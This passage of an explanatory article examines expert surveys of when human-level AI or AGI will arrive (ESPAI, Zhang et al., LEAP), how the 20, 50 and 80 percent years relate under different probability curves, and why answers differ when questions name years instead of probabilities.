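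The 2042 figure reflects what published authors thought in December 2024, so it may not represent what AI researchers think in late 2026. The age of the answers matters because these forecasts can change quickly. The 50 percent year moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were about 14 months apart.

### A survey from 2019 that went back to the same people

There were already many such surveys before ESPAI became a regular series. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 that had asked when human-level AI or AGI would arrive. Every survey's pooled date fell after 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. In the surveys since 2016, most fell between 2040 and 2070.

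Zhang's team ran their own survey in the autumn of 2019, writing to all 2,652 authors at the previous year's ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They received 524 responses, a response rate of 20 percent, or 11 percent counting only the 296 responses usable for the forecasts. Of the rest, 214 contained no answers to the forecasting questions, in some cases possibly because a technical error left questions out of part of the survey. The team sent out a corrected version the following March.

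In the survey, "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) meant machines that could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The pooled forecast of 289 people was a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2060. When the team reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with the same method, the 50 percent year was 2058, and they concluded that researchers' expectations had been stable.

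The change in wording makes that conclusion less secure. Beating the median worker at 90 percent of tasks is easier than beating all workers at every task, so researchers whose views hadn't changed should have given an earlier date in 2019, but the respondents that year gave almost the same one. Either they paid little attention to the exact definition, or the new sample was more pessimistic and the easier question offset this. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team had altered many of the questions, and the 2022 round went back to nearly all of the original ones.

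The second part of the study avoids this problem. Zhang's team wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, gave them the original definition of HLMI, and could match 49 respondents to their earlier answers. The pooled 50 percent year for these 49 had moved from 2062 to 2076, so HLMI had gone from 46 years away to 57 in a little over three years. The change was not statistically significant, and 49 people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The result does at least count against the idea that researchers had been moving their dates earlier before 2019.

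Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to ask the same respondents again for a forecast of AI progress, but the idea dates back at least to Michie's paired forms of 1972.

The 2019 respondents were much more optimistic about some tasks. Their 50 percent year for an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Researchers can evidently revise their forecasts of what machines will soon do in their own field without changing their date for machines that do nearly everything.

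### How LEAP questions its panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, started the LEAP panel in the summer of 2025. The panel's experts include AI scientists, AI company leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Members of the public answer some of the same questions for comparison. Panelists answer a questionnaire each month, called a wave, and give reasons as well as numbers. Each wave has its own themes, and earlier ones covered robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, and the use of AI in AI research.

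Because the panelists stay the same, the institute can repeat a question and know that any change comes from people changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave and compares it with the first. In both waves, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Over about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the 264 moved by no more than one level. When ESPAI's average changes, it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from the new set of respondents.

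Experts still disagree widely when a survey keeps the same panel. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 LEAP question, one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30 percent chance. These figures are presumably the cut-offs for the highest and lowest quarters, which would mean that half of the panel answered above 81 percent or below 30 percent.

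### LEAP's question about AGI

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
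- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute first asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* that such a system exists. It then asked what year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability to the first part. Assuming it happens, the median expert's 25, 50 and 75 percent years were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent, and a 50 percent year of 2047.

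It would be a mistake to report this as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050, because the 50 percent applies only to futures in which a majority agrees before 2100. To get the overall probability, one has to multiply by 0.8:

| Majority agrees by | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

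A person with exactly these views would have a 20 percent year of 2039 and an 80 percent year of 2099. Their 50 percent year would be when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 62.5 is 50. Since 62.5 is halfway between the 50 and 75 percent rows, the 50 percent year is about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between them. The median superforecaster's answers also give an overall probability of 40 percent by 2047.

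These overall figures come from arithmetic on the published medians; the survey did not report them. The expert with the median answer to the first part may not have the median answer to the second, and perhaps nobody on the panel holds this exact combination of views. The 80 percent year is especially unreliable, because up to half of the experts gave a probability below 80 percent and so have no 80 percent year this century.

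The condition about agreement makes the question easier to settle, because the institute can ask its panel. ESPAI has no such procedure for deciding whether HLMI has arrived. But the condition also means that forecasters have to predict when the panel will agree. If a system met the definition in 2040 and the panel argued about it until 2044, the right answer would be 2044. The delay could be long, since the definition covers "every" non-physical occupation and a sceptic could look for an exception in any of them. A majority could also be persuaded too early by an impressive system that falls short of the definition. Forecasts that run to 2100 also depend partly on who will be on the panel by then.

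The institute's summary isn't entirely consistent about how well a system must perform to count as AGI. The definition requires performance above the 90th percentile, but a footnote in the same report describes AGI as a system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a large occupation, thousands of people might be above the 90th percentile but well below the top.

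### Comparing these dates with a room poll

LEAP's date looks surprisingly late next to ESPAI's. ESPAI's respondents put HLMI at 50 percent by 2042, while LEAP's experts gave their version of AGI only about 40 percent by 2050. One would expect an earlier date from LEAP, because its target is easier, leaving out the physical work that HLMI includes, and because its panelists answered about 16 months after ESPAI's most recent respondents and had seen more progress. The need for majority agreement may explain some of the difference, as may the different mix of people and the different ways of combining their answers.

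ESPAI's other question reverses the comparison. Its respondents gave a 50 percent chance that all occupations would be automated by 2098, decades after the date LEAP's answers imply. So neither survey can show that the other's experts are too optimistic or too cautious, at least until someone asks both groups the same question.

A comparison with the Summit on Existential Security is a little firmer. The 50 percent years from the formal surveys are all at least nine years later than the Summit's median of 2033. Timing could explain part of the gap for ESPAI, whose respondents answered 14 months before the Summit's attendees. It doesn't explain the gap for LEAP, whose experts answered two months after the Summit, were asked only about non-physical work, and still gave much later dates.

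## Why are the 20, 50 and 80 percent years so far apart?

Dana, the invented respondent, gave 2030, 2036 and 2056 as her 20, 50 and 80 percent years, so her second gap is more than three times as long as her first. Real answers can be more lopsided. At the Oxford conference in 2011, the median 10 percent year was 22 years before the median 50 percent year, and the median 90 percent year was 100 years after it. Part of the reason is that AGI can't arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it can arrive. The spacing also depends on what the forecaster believes about progress.

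### A constant chance every year

Suppose someone thinks AGI needs one lucky discovery, which is as likely to come next year as in any later year. Call the yearly rate h. The chance that AGI still doesn't exist after t years is e^(−ht), so this person's curve is:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

Setting F(t) equal to p, written as a fraction, and solving for t gives the distance to the p percent year:

t = −ln(1 − p) / h

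If the 50 percent year is 10 years away, h is about 0.069, so the chance each year is slightly less than 7 percent. The 20 percent year is then 3.2 years away and the 80 percent year is 23.2 years away.

The second gap is longer because the chance that AGI still doesn't exist halves every ten years. It is 50 percent after ten years and 25 percent after twenty, and it takes another three years to fall to 20 percent. The yearly chance of AGI arriving stays the same, but it applies only to possible futures where AGI doesn't exist yet, and there are fewer of those each year. Whatever the median is, the 20 percent year is about a third as far away, and the 80 percent year about 2.3 times as far.

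The same curve appears in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but for task lengths rather than years. If an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

Few people would claim to know h. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated it with a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, he counted each calendar year as one attempt at building AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. In the rule's plain form, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures, so the estimated chance falls with each year without AGI. The probability that AGI has arrived then reaches p, written as a fraction, after another (n + 1) ×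 p/(1 − p) years. After nine failures, the 20, 50 and 80 percent years are 2.5, 10 and 40 years away.

The median is the same as before, but the 80 percent year is almost 17 years later, because someone who doesn't know the rate has to allow for the possibility that it is very low. Davidson found severe problems with the plain rule, which would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of trying. In his version, the user sets the chance of success on the first attempt and the date when serious attempts began.

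### Being wrong by a factor

If AGI had the same known chance of arriving every year, a decade of research would bring it no closer. Most people who forecast AGI instead estimate how much work remains and how quickly it is getting done, and either estimate may be off by some factor. Someone who expects AGI in ten years might think it fairly plausible that the work will take half or twice that time. If those are her 20 and 80 percent years, her three answers are 5, 10 and 20 years.

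The usual curve for this belief is the lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the waiting time:

t = m × e^(σz)

Here m is the median waiting time, σ is the forecaster's uncertainty, and z is the threshold's position on a standard bell curve. The value of z is −0.84 for 20 percent, 0 for 50 percent and 0.84 for 80 percent. Because the outer two values are equally far from zero, the 50 percent waiting time is the same multiple of the 20 percent time as the 80 percent time is of the 50. An ordinary bell curve, with errors in years rather than factors, would give 5, 10 and 15 years. It is better suited to a project with a construction schedule, such as a bridge, than to a technology nobody has built.

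| Belief about when AGI arrives | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known yearly chance | 3.2 years | 10 years | 23.2 years |
| Constant, unknown yearly chance (nine failures) | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Lognormal, factor of 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Lognormal, factor of 5 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

In the factor-of-2 case, the yearly chance starts near zero, reaches almost 10 percent around the tenth year and then slowly declines. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls AGI timelines "very lognormal", but he expects a much steeper decline. He argues that AI has advanced mainly because the computing power used to train leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year, and that this growth can't continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. After that, progress would have to come from better algorithms, where the easy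 gains will also run out, so the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply.

The factor-of-5 row fits that belief better. There, the yearly chance falls from about 9 percent in the second year to 4 percent in the tenth and 1.5 percent in the fiftieth. But a lognormal curve is smooth, and Patel's argument implies a bend around 2030. Someone who accepts that argument should probably draw the bend by hand.

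### The chance that AGI never arrives

All of these curves eventually reach 100 percent. Suppose a person puts the chance that AGI ever arrives at *a*, and let G(t) be her curve for the futures in which it does. Then:

F(t) = a × G(t)

Her p percent year is the year in which G reaches p/a. Suppose the yearly chance is again constant, with a median of 10 years if AGI arrives at all. Adding a 15 percent chance that it never arrives moves the 20, 50 and 80 percent years from 3.2, 10 and 23.2 years away to 3.9, 12.8 and 40.9. The 20 percent year is then about eight months later, and the 80 percent year almost 18 years later. If she gives "never" a chance of 20 percent or more, she has no 80 percent year.

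The "never" share also grows as years pass without AGI. If this person waits six years without seeing AGI and learns nothing else, her chance that it will never arrive rises from 15 to 21 percent, because arrival in those six years has been ruled out. Her 80 percent year was originally 40.9 years away, but she no longer has one, because she now gives AGI only a 79 percent chance of ever arriving.

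Some polls have recorded how common such doubts are. Müller and Bostrom let the 170 respondents in their email poll tick "never" instead of choosing a year. Two respondents (1.2 percent) did so for the 10 percent threshold, 7 (4.1 percent) for 50 percent and 28 (16.5 percent) for 90 percent. Ticking "never" at 90 percent means giving AGI less than a 90 percent chance of ever existing, not expecting that it never will, and most of those 28 people still had a 50 percent year. The poll had no 80 percent threshold, but the number of people without an 80 percent year must be between 7 and 28.

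Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median 50 percent year, but their median 90 percent year of 2075 covers only the respondents who gave a year. If everyone else gave a year, counting the 28 "never" answers as later than all of them would move the median from the middle of the list of years, ordered from earliest to latest, to about 60 percent of the way up.

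The number of "never" ticks may also understate how many respondents doubt that AGI will ever arrive. In an earlier question about promising research approaches, 17.8 percent of respondents selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that answer should mean "never" at every threshold.

Analysts can unintentionally remove respondents' doubts that AGI will ever arrive. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, a smooth shape with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's answers. They warn that such a curve must eventually reach 100 percent, even if the respondent thinks AGI may never come. They say this probably makes the combined forecast too steep. For example, if a respondent would never go above 85 percent, the fitted curve still does. An 80 or 90 percent year read from such a curve is therefore less reliable than a 20 percent year.

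The formula for F(t) also converts *conditional* dates, which assume that AGI arrives, into unconditional ones. With the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP dates and the experts' 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, it gave a 20 percent year of 2039, a 50 percent year of about 2057 and an 80 percent year at the end of the century.

Other experts could agree with LEAP's conditional dates and still have very different unconditional ones. By linear interpolation, the 50 percent year would be about 2052 if the chance of arrival this century were 95 percent, and about 2077 if it were 60 percent. The 20 percent year would move much less, from slightly before 2039 to about 2043.

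Multiplying one group median by another only approximates the experts' median chance that AGI arrives by a given year. For example, three experts might put the chance that AGI arrives at 60, 80 and 90 percent, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 50, 30 and 80 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' own chances of arrival by 2050 are 30, 24 and 72 percent, with a median of 30. Multiplying the medians works when the experts who most doubt that AGI will arrive also expect it latest, and we can't tell from the published LEAP medians whether they do.

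### What moves each year, and who needs it

A surprising route to AGI has the largest proportional effect on the 20 percent year. In the earlier example of a constant yearly chance with a median of 10 years, suppose a new result persuades someone that there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in exactly two years, with everything else unchanged. Her 20 percent year moves from 3.2 to 2 years away, her 50 percent year from 10 to 8.5, and her 80 percent year from 23.2 to 21.7. Each moves by one to one and a half years, which is more than a third of the time before the 20 percent year but only about 6 percent of the time before the 80 percent year.

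Obstacles such as a long halt in chip production or a treaty against building AGI would mostly affect the 80 percent year, as the 15 percent "never" share did, if the poll's conditions allow respondents to consider them. The 50 percent year mostly reflects how fast a person expects ordinary progress to be. It can stay the same while the 20 and 80 percent years move by decades, as they do across the four rows of the table above.

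Different decisions therefore need different thresholds. A precaution is worth paying for when the chance that AGI arrives during the period it covers is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would prevent if AGI arrived. The relevant date is the 20 percent year if the precaution costs a fifth of the loss, and the 50 percent year if it costs half. A government that wants a testing laboratory ready by its 20 percent year of 2030, and needs four years to build it, would have to start in 2026, even if its 50 percent year were 2045.

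Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that security policies against dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building AI testing capacity too early. They would support research and training whatever the timeline, and let labour policy respond to job losses as they appear. But labour policy still needs some kind of date, because governments need years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance.

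They also give reasons not to rely too heavily on early dates. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. Taken to extremes, the argument that disaster would do more harm than caution could justify almost any precaution. The ratio C/L limits this in principle, because a precaution with a higher cost needs a higher probability to justify it. In practice, C includes costs that are hard to count, and leaving them out makes an early date look like a stronger argument for precaution than it is.

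Some decisions require confidence that AGI will have arrived by a given year. A foundation might refuse to fund a twenty-year project because it expects AI to do the work sooner. If the foundation is wrong, the work doesn't get done, so it should want something like an 80 percent chance of AGI within those twenty years. A 50 percent year twenty years away wouldn't justify the refusal, because there would be an even chance that AGI wouldn't arrive in time.

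None of these years shows whether an action would help. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening gives officials little idea whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### One belief, several headlines

Dana could tell a newspaper that there is a one in five chance of AGI by 2030, or that there is a one in five chance it won't have arrived by the end of 2056. Both statements match her beliefs, but the first sounds alarming and the second reassuring.

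Some public disagreement about timelines may come from this kind of selective quotation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *Broad Timelines* that people worried about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative commentators stress that ten or twenty years is more likely, and he believes both claims.

Ord uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His 10 percent year was 2027, his 50 percent year was 2030 and his 90 percent year was later than 2050. It would be correct to report the median as "four years", but Ord thinks almost everyone would take that to mean three to five years, and would start complaining once 2030 passed.

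Journalists have also mixed up different points on a curve. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that *The Washington Post* had compared the team's old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. On the curve Ord describes, the most likely year and the median are two years apart, so comparing them would show a two-year delay even if Kokotajlo hadn't changed his mind. The team accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

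### How 20/50/80 compares with other sets of thresholds

Most of the polls so far used 10, 50 and 90 percent or 25, 50 and 75 percent. The same beliefs give noticeably different ranges depending on the set:

| Thresholds | Chance that AGI arrives within the range | Constant yearly chance | Lognormal, factor of 2 | Constant chance, 15% "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | 50% | 4.2 to 20 years | 5.7 to 17.4 | 5.0 to 30.9 |
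| 20% to 80% | 60% | 3.2 to 23.2 | 5 to 20 | 3.9 to 40.9 |
| 10% to 90% | 80% | 1.5 to 33.2 | 3.5 to 28.7 | 1.8 to no year |

The true date should fall outside the range from the 20 to the 80 percent year two times in five, so those years are not outer limits. The 10 and 90 percent years cover more of what a person considers possible, but they require finer judgements about unlikely outcomes, and more people will have no 90 percent year to give. With 25, 50 and 75 percent, the respondent only has to divide the future into four equally likely parts, but anyone who sees up to a 25 percent chance that AGI never arrives can answer every question without revealing it.

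Converting between sets of percentages requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. ESPAI's 2023 forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Counting from 2023, a lognormal curve through those two points puts the 20 percent year around 2030, and a constant yearly chance with the same median puts it around 2031. For the 80 percent year, the lognormal curve gives about 2101 and the constant chance about 2079. The 20 percent estimate is fairly reliable because it lies between two points the survey reported, while the 80 percent estimate lies beyond them and can vary by decades depending on the curve.

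Readers may not want three numbers. In the comments under Ord's post, one person suggested giving the 25, 50 and 75 percent years, because American universities publish the range of the middle half of their students' test scores and families seem to understand it. Another replied that more than 90 percent of the people he knew would find three numbers more confusing than two. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This conveys an early risk and a central view without percentages, but includes nothing equivalent to the 80 percent year.

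### Planning for the whole range

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree, so someone with a narrow forecast has to be almost sure that she sees the matter more clearly than equally able people who disagree with her. His second reason is that many of those people have broad forecasts themselves, including Kokotajlo, whom others often cite as having short timelines.

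Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 50 percent year is 2038, about 12 years away, and his 10 and 90 percent years are about 3 and 100 years away. The wait until his 50 percent year is thus about four times the wait until his 10 percent year. If his forecast were lognormal, the wait until his 90 percent year would be longer by the same factor, or about 48 years. It is about twice that, so he evidently gives considerable weight to a very long wait.

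He objects to planning as if the most likely period were certain. He reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. Preparing only for the next term would therefore ignore almost two thirds of the probability. He also criticises officials who treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

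Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people working on AI safety may already be planning too much around one. He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Founding a research field or training students can be even more valuable if there is enough time.

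One commenter agreed that forecasts should be wide but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He argued that short-timeline scenarios are more dangerous and more neglected, and easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. He also thought work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if it comes early. He gave the full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. Another commenter disputed Ord's description of the safety community. In his experience, people researching problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals) almost never explained how anyone would solve those problems if AGI came soon.

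The dates matter more to this argument than the agreement about wide forecasts suggests. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. With Ord's 20 percent chance of arrival within five years, the early project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in its scenario as the later project would in its own. With the commenter's 50 percent, it only has to do more good than the later project. The two forecasts concern different milestones, and work that helps in both scenarios makes the comparison less simple, but this difference in probability could explain much of the disagreement.

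Whether early work does that much more good depends on who does it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors describe as rough, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, it estimates that preventing an AI takeover would secure a future worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because a fast transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

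The note finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that standard. Funders probably don't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, the note favours scenarios more than ten years away. A difference in probability can easily outweigh an advantage of 30 to 50 percent, so even a researcher who meets the standard needs to know her 20 percent year before she can choose.

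Ord returned to the question in an interview that Rob Wiblin (2026) recorded in July. He accepted that work on short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather have people specialise in different periods so that the community covers the whole range. His 50 percent year was still 2038, and he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

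## Do people answer differently when given years instead of probabilities?

Yes, the answers differ widely. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the pooled 50 percent year for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents given probabilities and 34 years away among those given years. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, so the two groups should have held similar views before they read the question.

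In calendar years, the first group said 2040 and the second said 2057. The survey's headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which the paper reports as one of its main results. The shift still holds, because both rounds used both forms, and even the second group's estimate of 34 years is shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022. But anyone who compares ESPAI with a poll that used only one form could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a difference of opinion.

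### What respondents typed

The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves the team fitted to people's answers. Adamczewski also published the answers themselves. The "probabilities group" below saw probabilities and answered in years, and the "years group" saw years and answered in probabilities.

| Years from the survey | Probabilities group, median | Years group, median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
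| 10 | not asked | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

A median of years can be fairly compared with a median of probabilities. If half of a group says the chance reaches 50 percent within 20 years, that half must put the chance at 20 years at 50 percent or more. So if the two groups had the same beliefs and answered consistently, the group given years would have had a median of about 50 percent for 20 years, but its median was 30 percent.

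Oddly, the wait doubled from one group to the other at both the 10 and 50 percent levels, as it did in the pooled figure. The median 10 percent year was 5 years away in one group and 10 in the other, and the median 50 percent year was 20 and 40 years away, respectively. The pooled figures are slightly lower than the medians because the team averages people's probabilities. The years group's average answers were 34.7 percent for 20 years and 54.6 percent for 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50 percent at about 35 years, close to the published 34.

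Sceptics' timelines were also twice as long in the years group. The most sceptical 15 percent of the probabilities group put their 10 percent year at least 20 years away, while the most sceptical 15 percent of the years group gave at most a 10 percent chance of arrival within 40 years. The gap was smaller among optimists, where the top 15 percent gave at least even odds of arrival within 7 years in the probabilities group and within 10 years in the years group.

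The occupation questions show the same effect. Respondents estimated when machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson better and more cheaply than a person. About 85 percent of the probabilities group named 2043 or earlier as the year for a 50 percent chance. The years group gave a median chance of 50 percent by 2043, and a quarter of them gave 30 percent or lower. Their median for 2073 was 90 percent, although about 85 percent of the probabilities group had put their 90 percent year before 2073.

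For the automation of all occupations, people given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent gave median answers of 40, 70 and 100 years. People given 10, 20 and 50 years gave median probabilities of 0, 2 and 10 percent. The second group therefore put the 10 percent year 50 years away instead of 40, an increase of a quarter, so the doubling found for HLMI isn't a general rule.

### How good the evidence is

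The effect first appeared in 2016, when Grace and colleagues found it in all the prediction questions of that year's survey and in the pilot studies before it. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI researchers. But AI Impacts rates the evidence as "modest".

The supplement to the 2016 paper has a regression that predicts the natural logarithm of each respondent's wait until a 50 percent chance of HLMI from their gender, citations, seniority, region and question form. The coefficient for the probabilities form is −0.34 (standard error 0.17, p = 0.044). The objection by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that no statistical analysis supported the 2016 finding is therefore a little too strong.

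A coefficient of −0.34 means predicted waits in the probabilities group were about 29 percent shorter, other things being equal. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 49 percent shorter, so the 2016 result is compatible with almost no effect and, barely, with the halving in 2023. The regression covers only HLMI, so the objection still applies to the claim that the effect appeared in every question.

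Another doubt came up in an online discussion of how the 2016 forecasts had turned out, where one commenter wasn't convinced that the effect was systematic. The commenter picked ten milestones for which the two forms could be compared over ten years. The form that named years gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

Ten milestones are too few to tell whether the form of the question matters. If it made no difference, five or more of the seven untied comparisons would come out later for the years group about 23 percent of the time. A real effect could also easily produce two reversals, because only 24 to 52 people answered about each milestone in 2016, and they were split between the forms. The 2022 and 2023 surveys are better evidence. Each task had about 250 respondents in 2023, and Grace and colleagues report that forecasts were systematically later in the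 years group in both surveys.

It is less clear whether the effect exists outside AI. AI Impacts wrote that it had not seen this bias elsewhere. The 2016 paper, by many of the same people, says that earlier forecasting research had found differences between the two forms, citing the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and others. Both statements could be true if the earlier differences were of another kind, such as how widely people spread their probabilities.

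Gruetzemacher's own survey may be an exception. In the summer of 2018, his team recruited attendees at three AI conferences and got 164 complete responses. In one question, respondents were given years and estimated what share of the tasks people are paid to do AI systems could feasibly perform. The median answers were 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. If the share rises in a straight line between the five- and ten-year medians, it reaches 50 percent after seven and a half years. In another question, the same people gave the years by which there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI systems could do half of all such tasks. The median 50 percent year was ten years away.

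Here, naming years produced the earlier date. The comparison is rough, because the first question asked for a single best estimate and the second asked about probabilities. But it suggests that the later dates in ESPAI may come more from having to assign a probability to a year than from seeing the year on the page.

### Explanations and how they fit the numbers

Nobody has established why the gap exists, but the ESPAI answers can show which of the obvious explanations are not enough on their own.

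The answers about all occupations are evidence against anchoring, the idea that the years group took 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about when HLMI was due and stayed close to them. The probabilities group put the 50 percent year for all occupations 70 years away, later than any date the years group saw, so anchoring should have made the years group's forecasts earlier. But the years group gave a 10 percent chance within 50 years, compared with about 23 percent from a straight line through the probabilities group's medians, so its forecast was later.

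The numbers in a question can strongly affect the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a study led by Ezra Karger, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower among people who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. An anchor that strong could well affect AGI dates too, but the dates in the ESPAI form don't seem to have such a strong effect.

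Today's date is another anchor, and it may matter more. Someone who has to name a year probably starts from today and counts forwards, and if she stops too soon, all her years will be too early. This would shorten every wait by a similar proportion, which is roughly what happened with HLMI. This is only a guess, and the survey didn't record how people arrived at their answers.

All six HLMI medians are round numbers, so people clearly weren't calculating to the nearest year. But rounding 18 or 23 years to 20 shifts an answer by only two or three years, and in opposite directions. Rounding can't turn a median of 40 years into 20. It may matter more for small probabilities, since a person who gives something a 2 percent chance might just write zero. The median chance that all occupations could be automated within ten years was exactly zero.

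Respondents might be reluctant to state high probabilities because writing "90 percent" next to a date feels like a commitment. If this were the whole explanation, the groups would agree at 10 percent and diverge only at higher probabilities. But for HLMI, the time until a 10 percent chance was already twice as long in one group as in the other. Respondents also readily stated high probabilities when the event seemed close enough. More than a quarter of the years group gave a 100 percent chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073.

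*Ranges that are too narrow.* People who estimate a range for an unknown quantity often make it too narrow because they are overconfident. In the probabilities group, that would make the 10 percent year too late and the 90 percent year too early, and leave the 50 percent year about the same. But the 10 percent year was earlier in this group than in the years group. The lower half of the range wasn't proportionally narrower either, since the median 50 percent year was four times as far away as the median 10 percent year in both groups. Overconfidence could still have made the 90 percent year too early, but the years group gave no answers for dates beyond 40 years, so there is no figure to compare it with.

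Some respondents may misread the question by missing that the chance of HLMI within 20 years includes the chance that it arrives within the first ten. They might split 100 percent between the three dates, for instance as 20, 30 and 50. Those numbers look coherent because they rise, but the respondent may mean that HLMI is certain within 40 years. Grace and colleagues found some signs of this when they cleaned the 2023 data. Of the 196 people whose probabilities fell over time, seven had given answers that added up to exactly 100 percent. Most people seem to have read the form correctly, because the median salesperson answers for 2043 and 2073 alone add up to 140 percent.

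### Doubts that one form hides

Another explanation fits part of the gap better. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive may have no 90 percent year, so she has to reject the question and type "never". Respondents given years could express the same doubt by writing a lower probability.

Adamczewski's averages show that people in the probabilities group rarely answered "never." The survey team counted each "never" as 100 million years, so a single one among the group's roughly 857 people would raise the average by about 117,000 years. The average for the 90 percent year was about 457,000 years, so at most four people can have answered "never" for it. Nobody can have answered "never" for the 50 percent year, because its average was 1,310 years.

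In the poll by Müller and Bostrom, which had a "never" box, 16.5 percent ticked it for the 90 percent year, about 35 times the rate in ESPAI. The two surveys were a decade apart and reached different people, but ESPAI defines HLMI more strictly, which should have produced more doubters. Many ESPAI respondents probably had such doubts and typed a large number such as 100 because the form had no "never" box.

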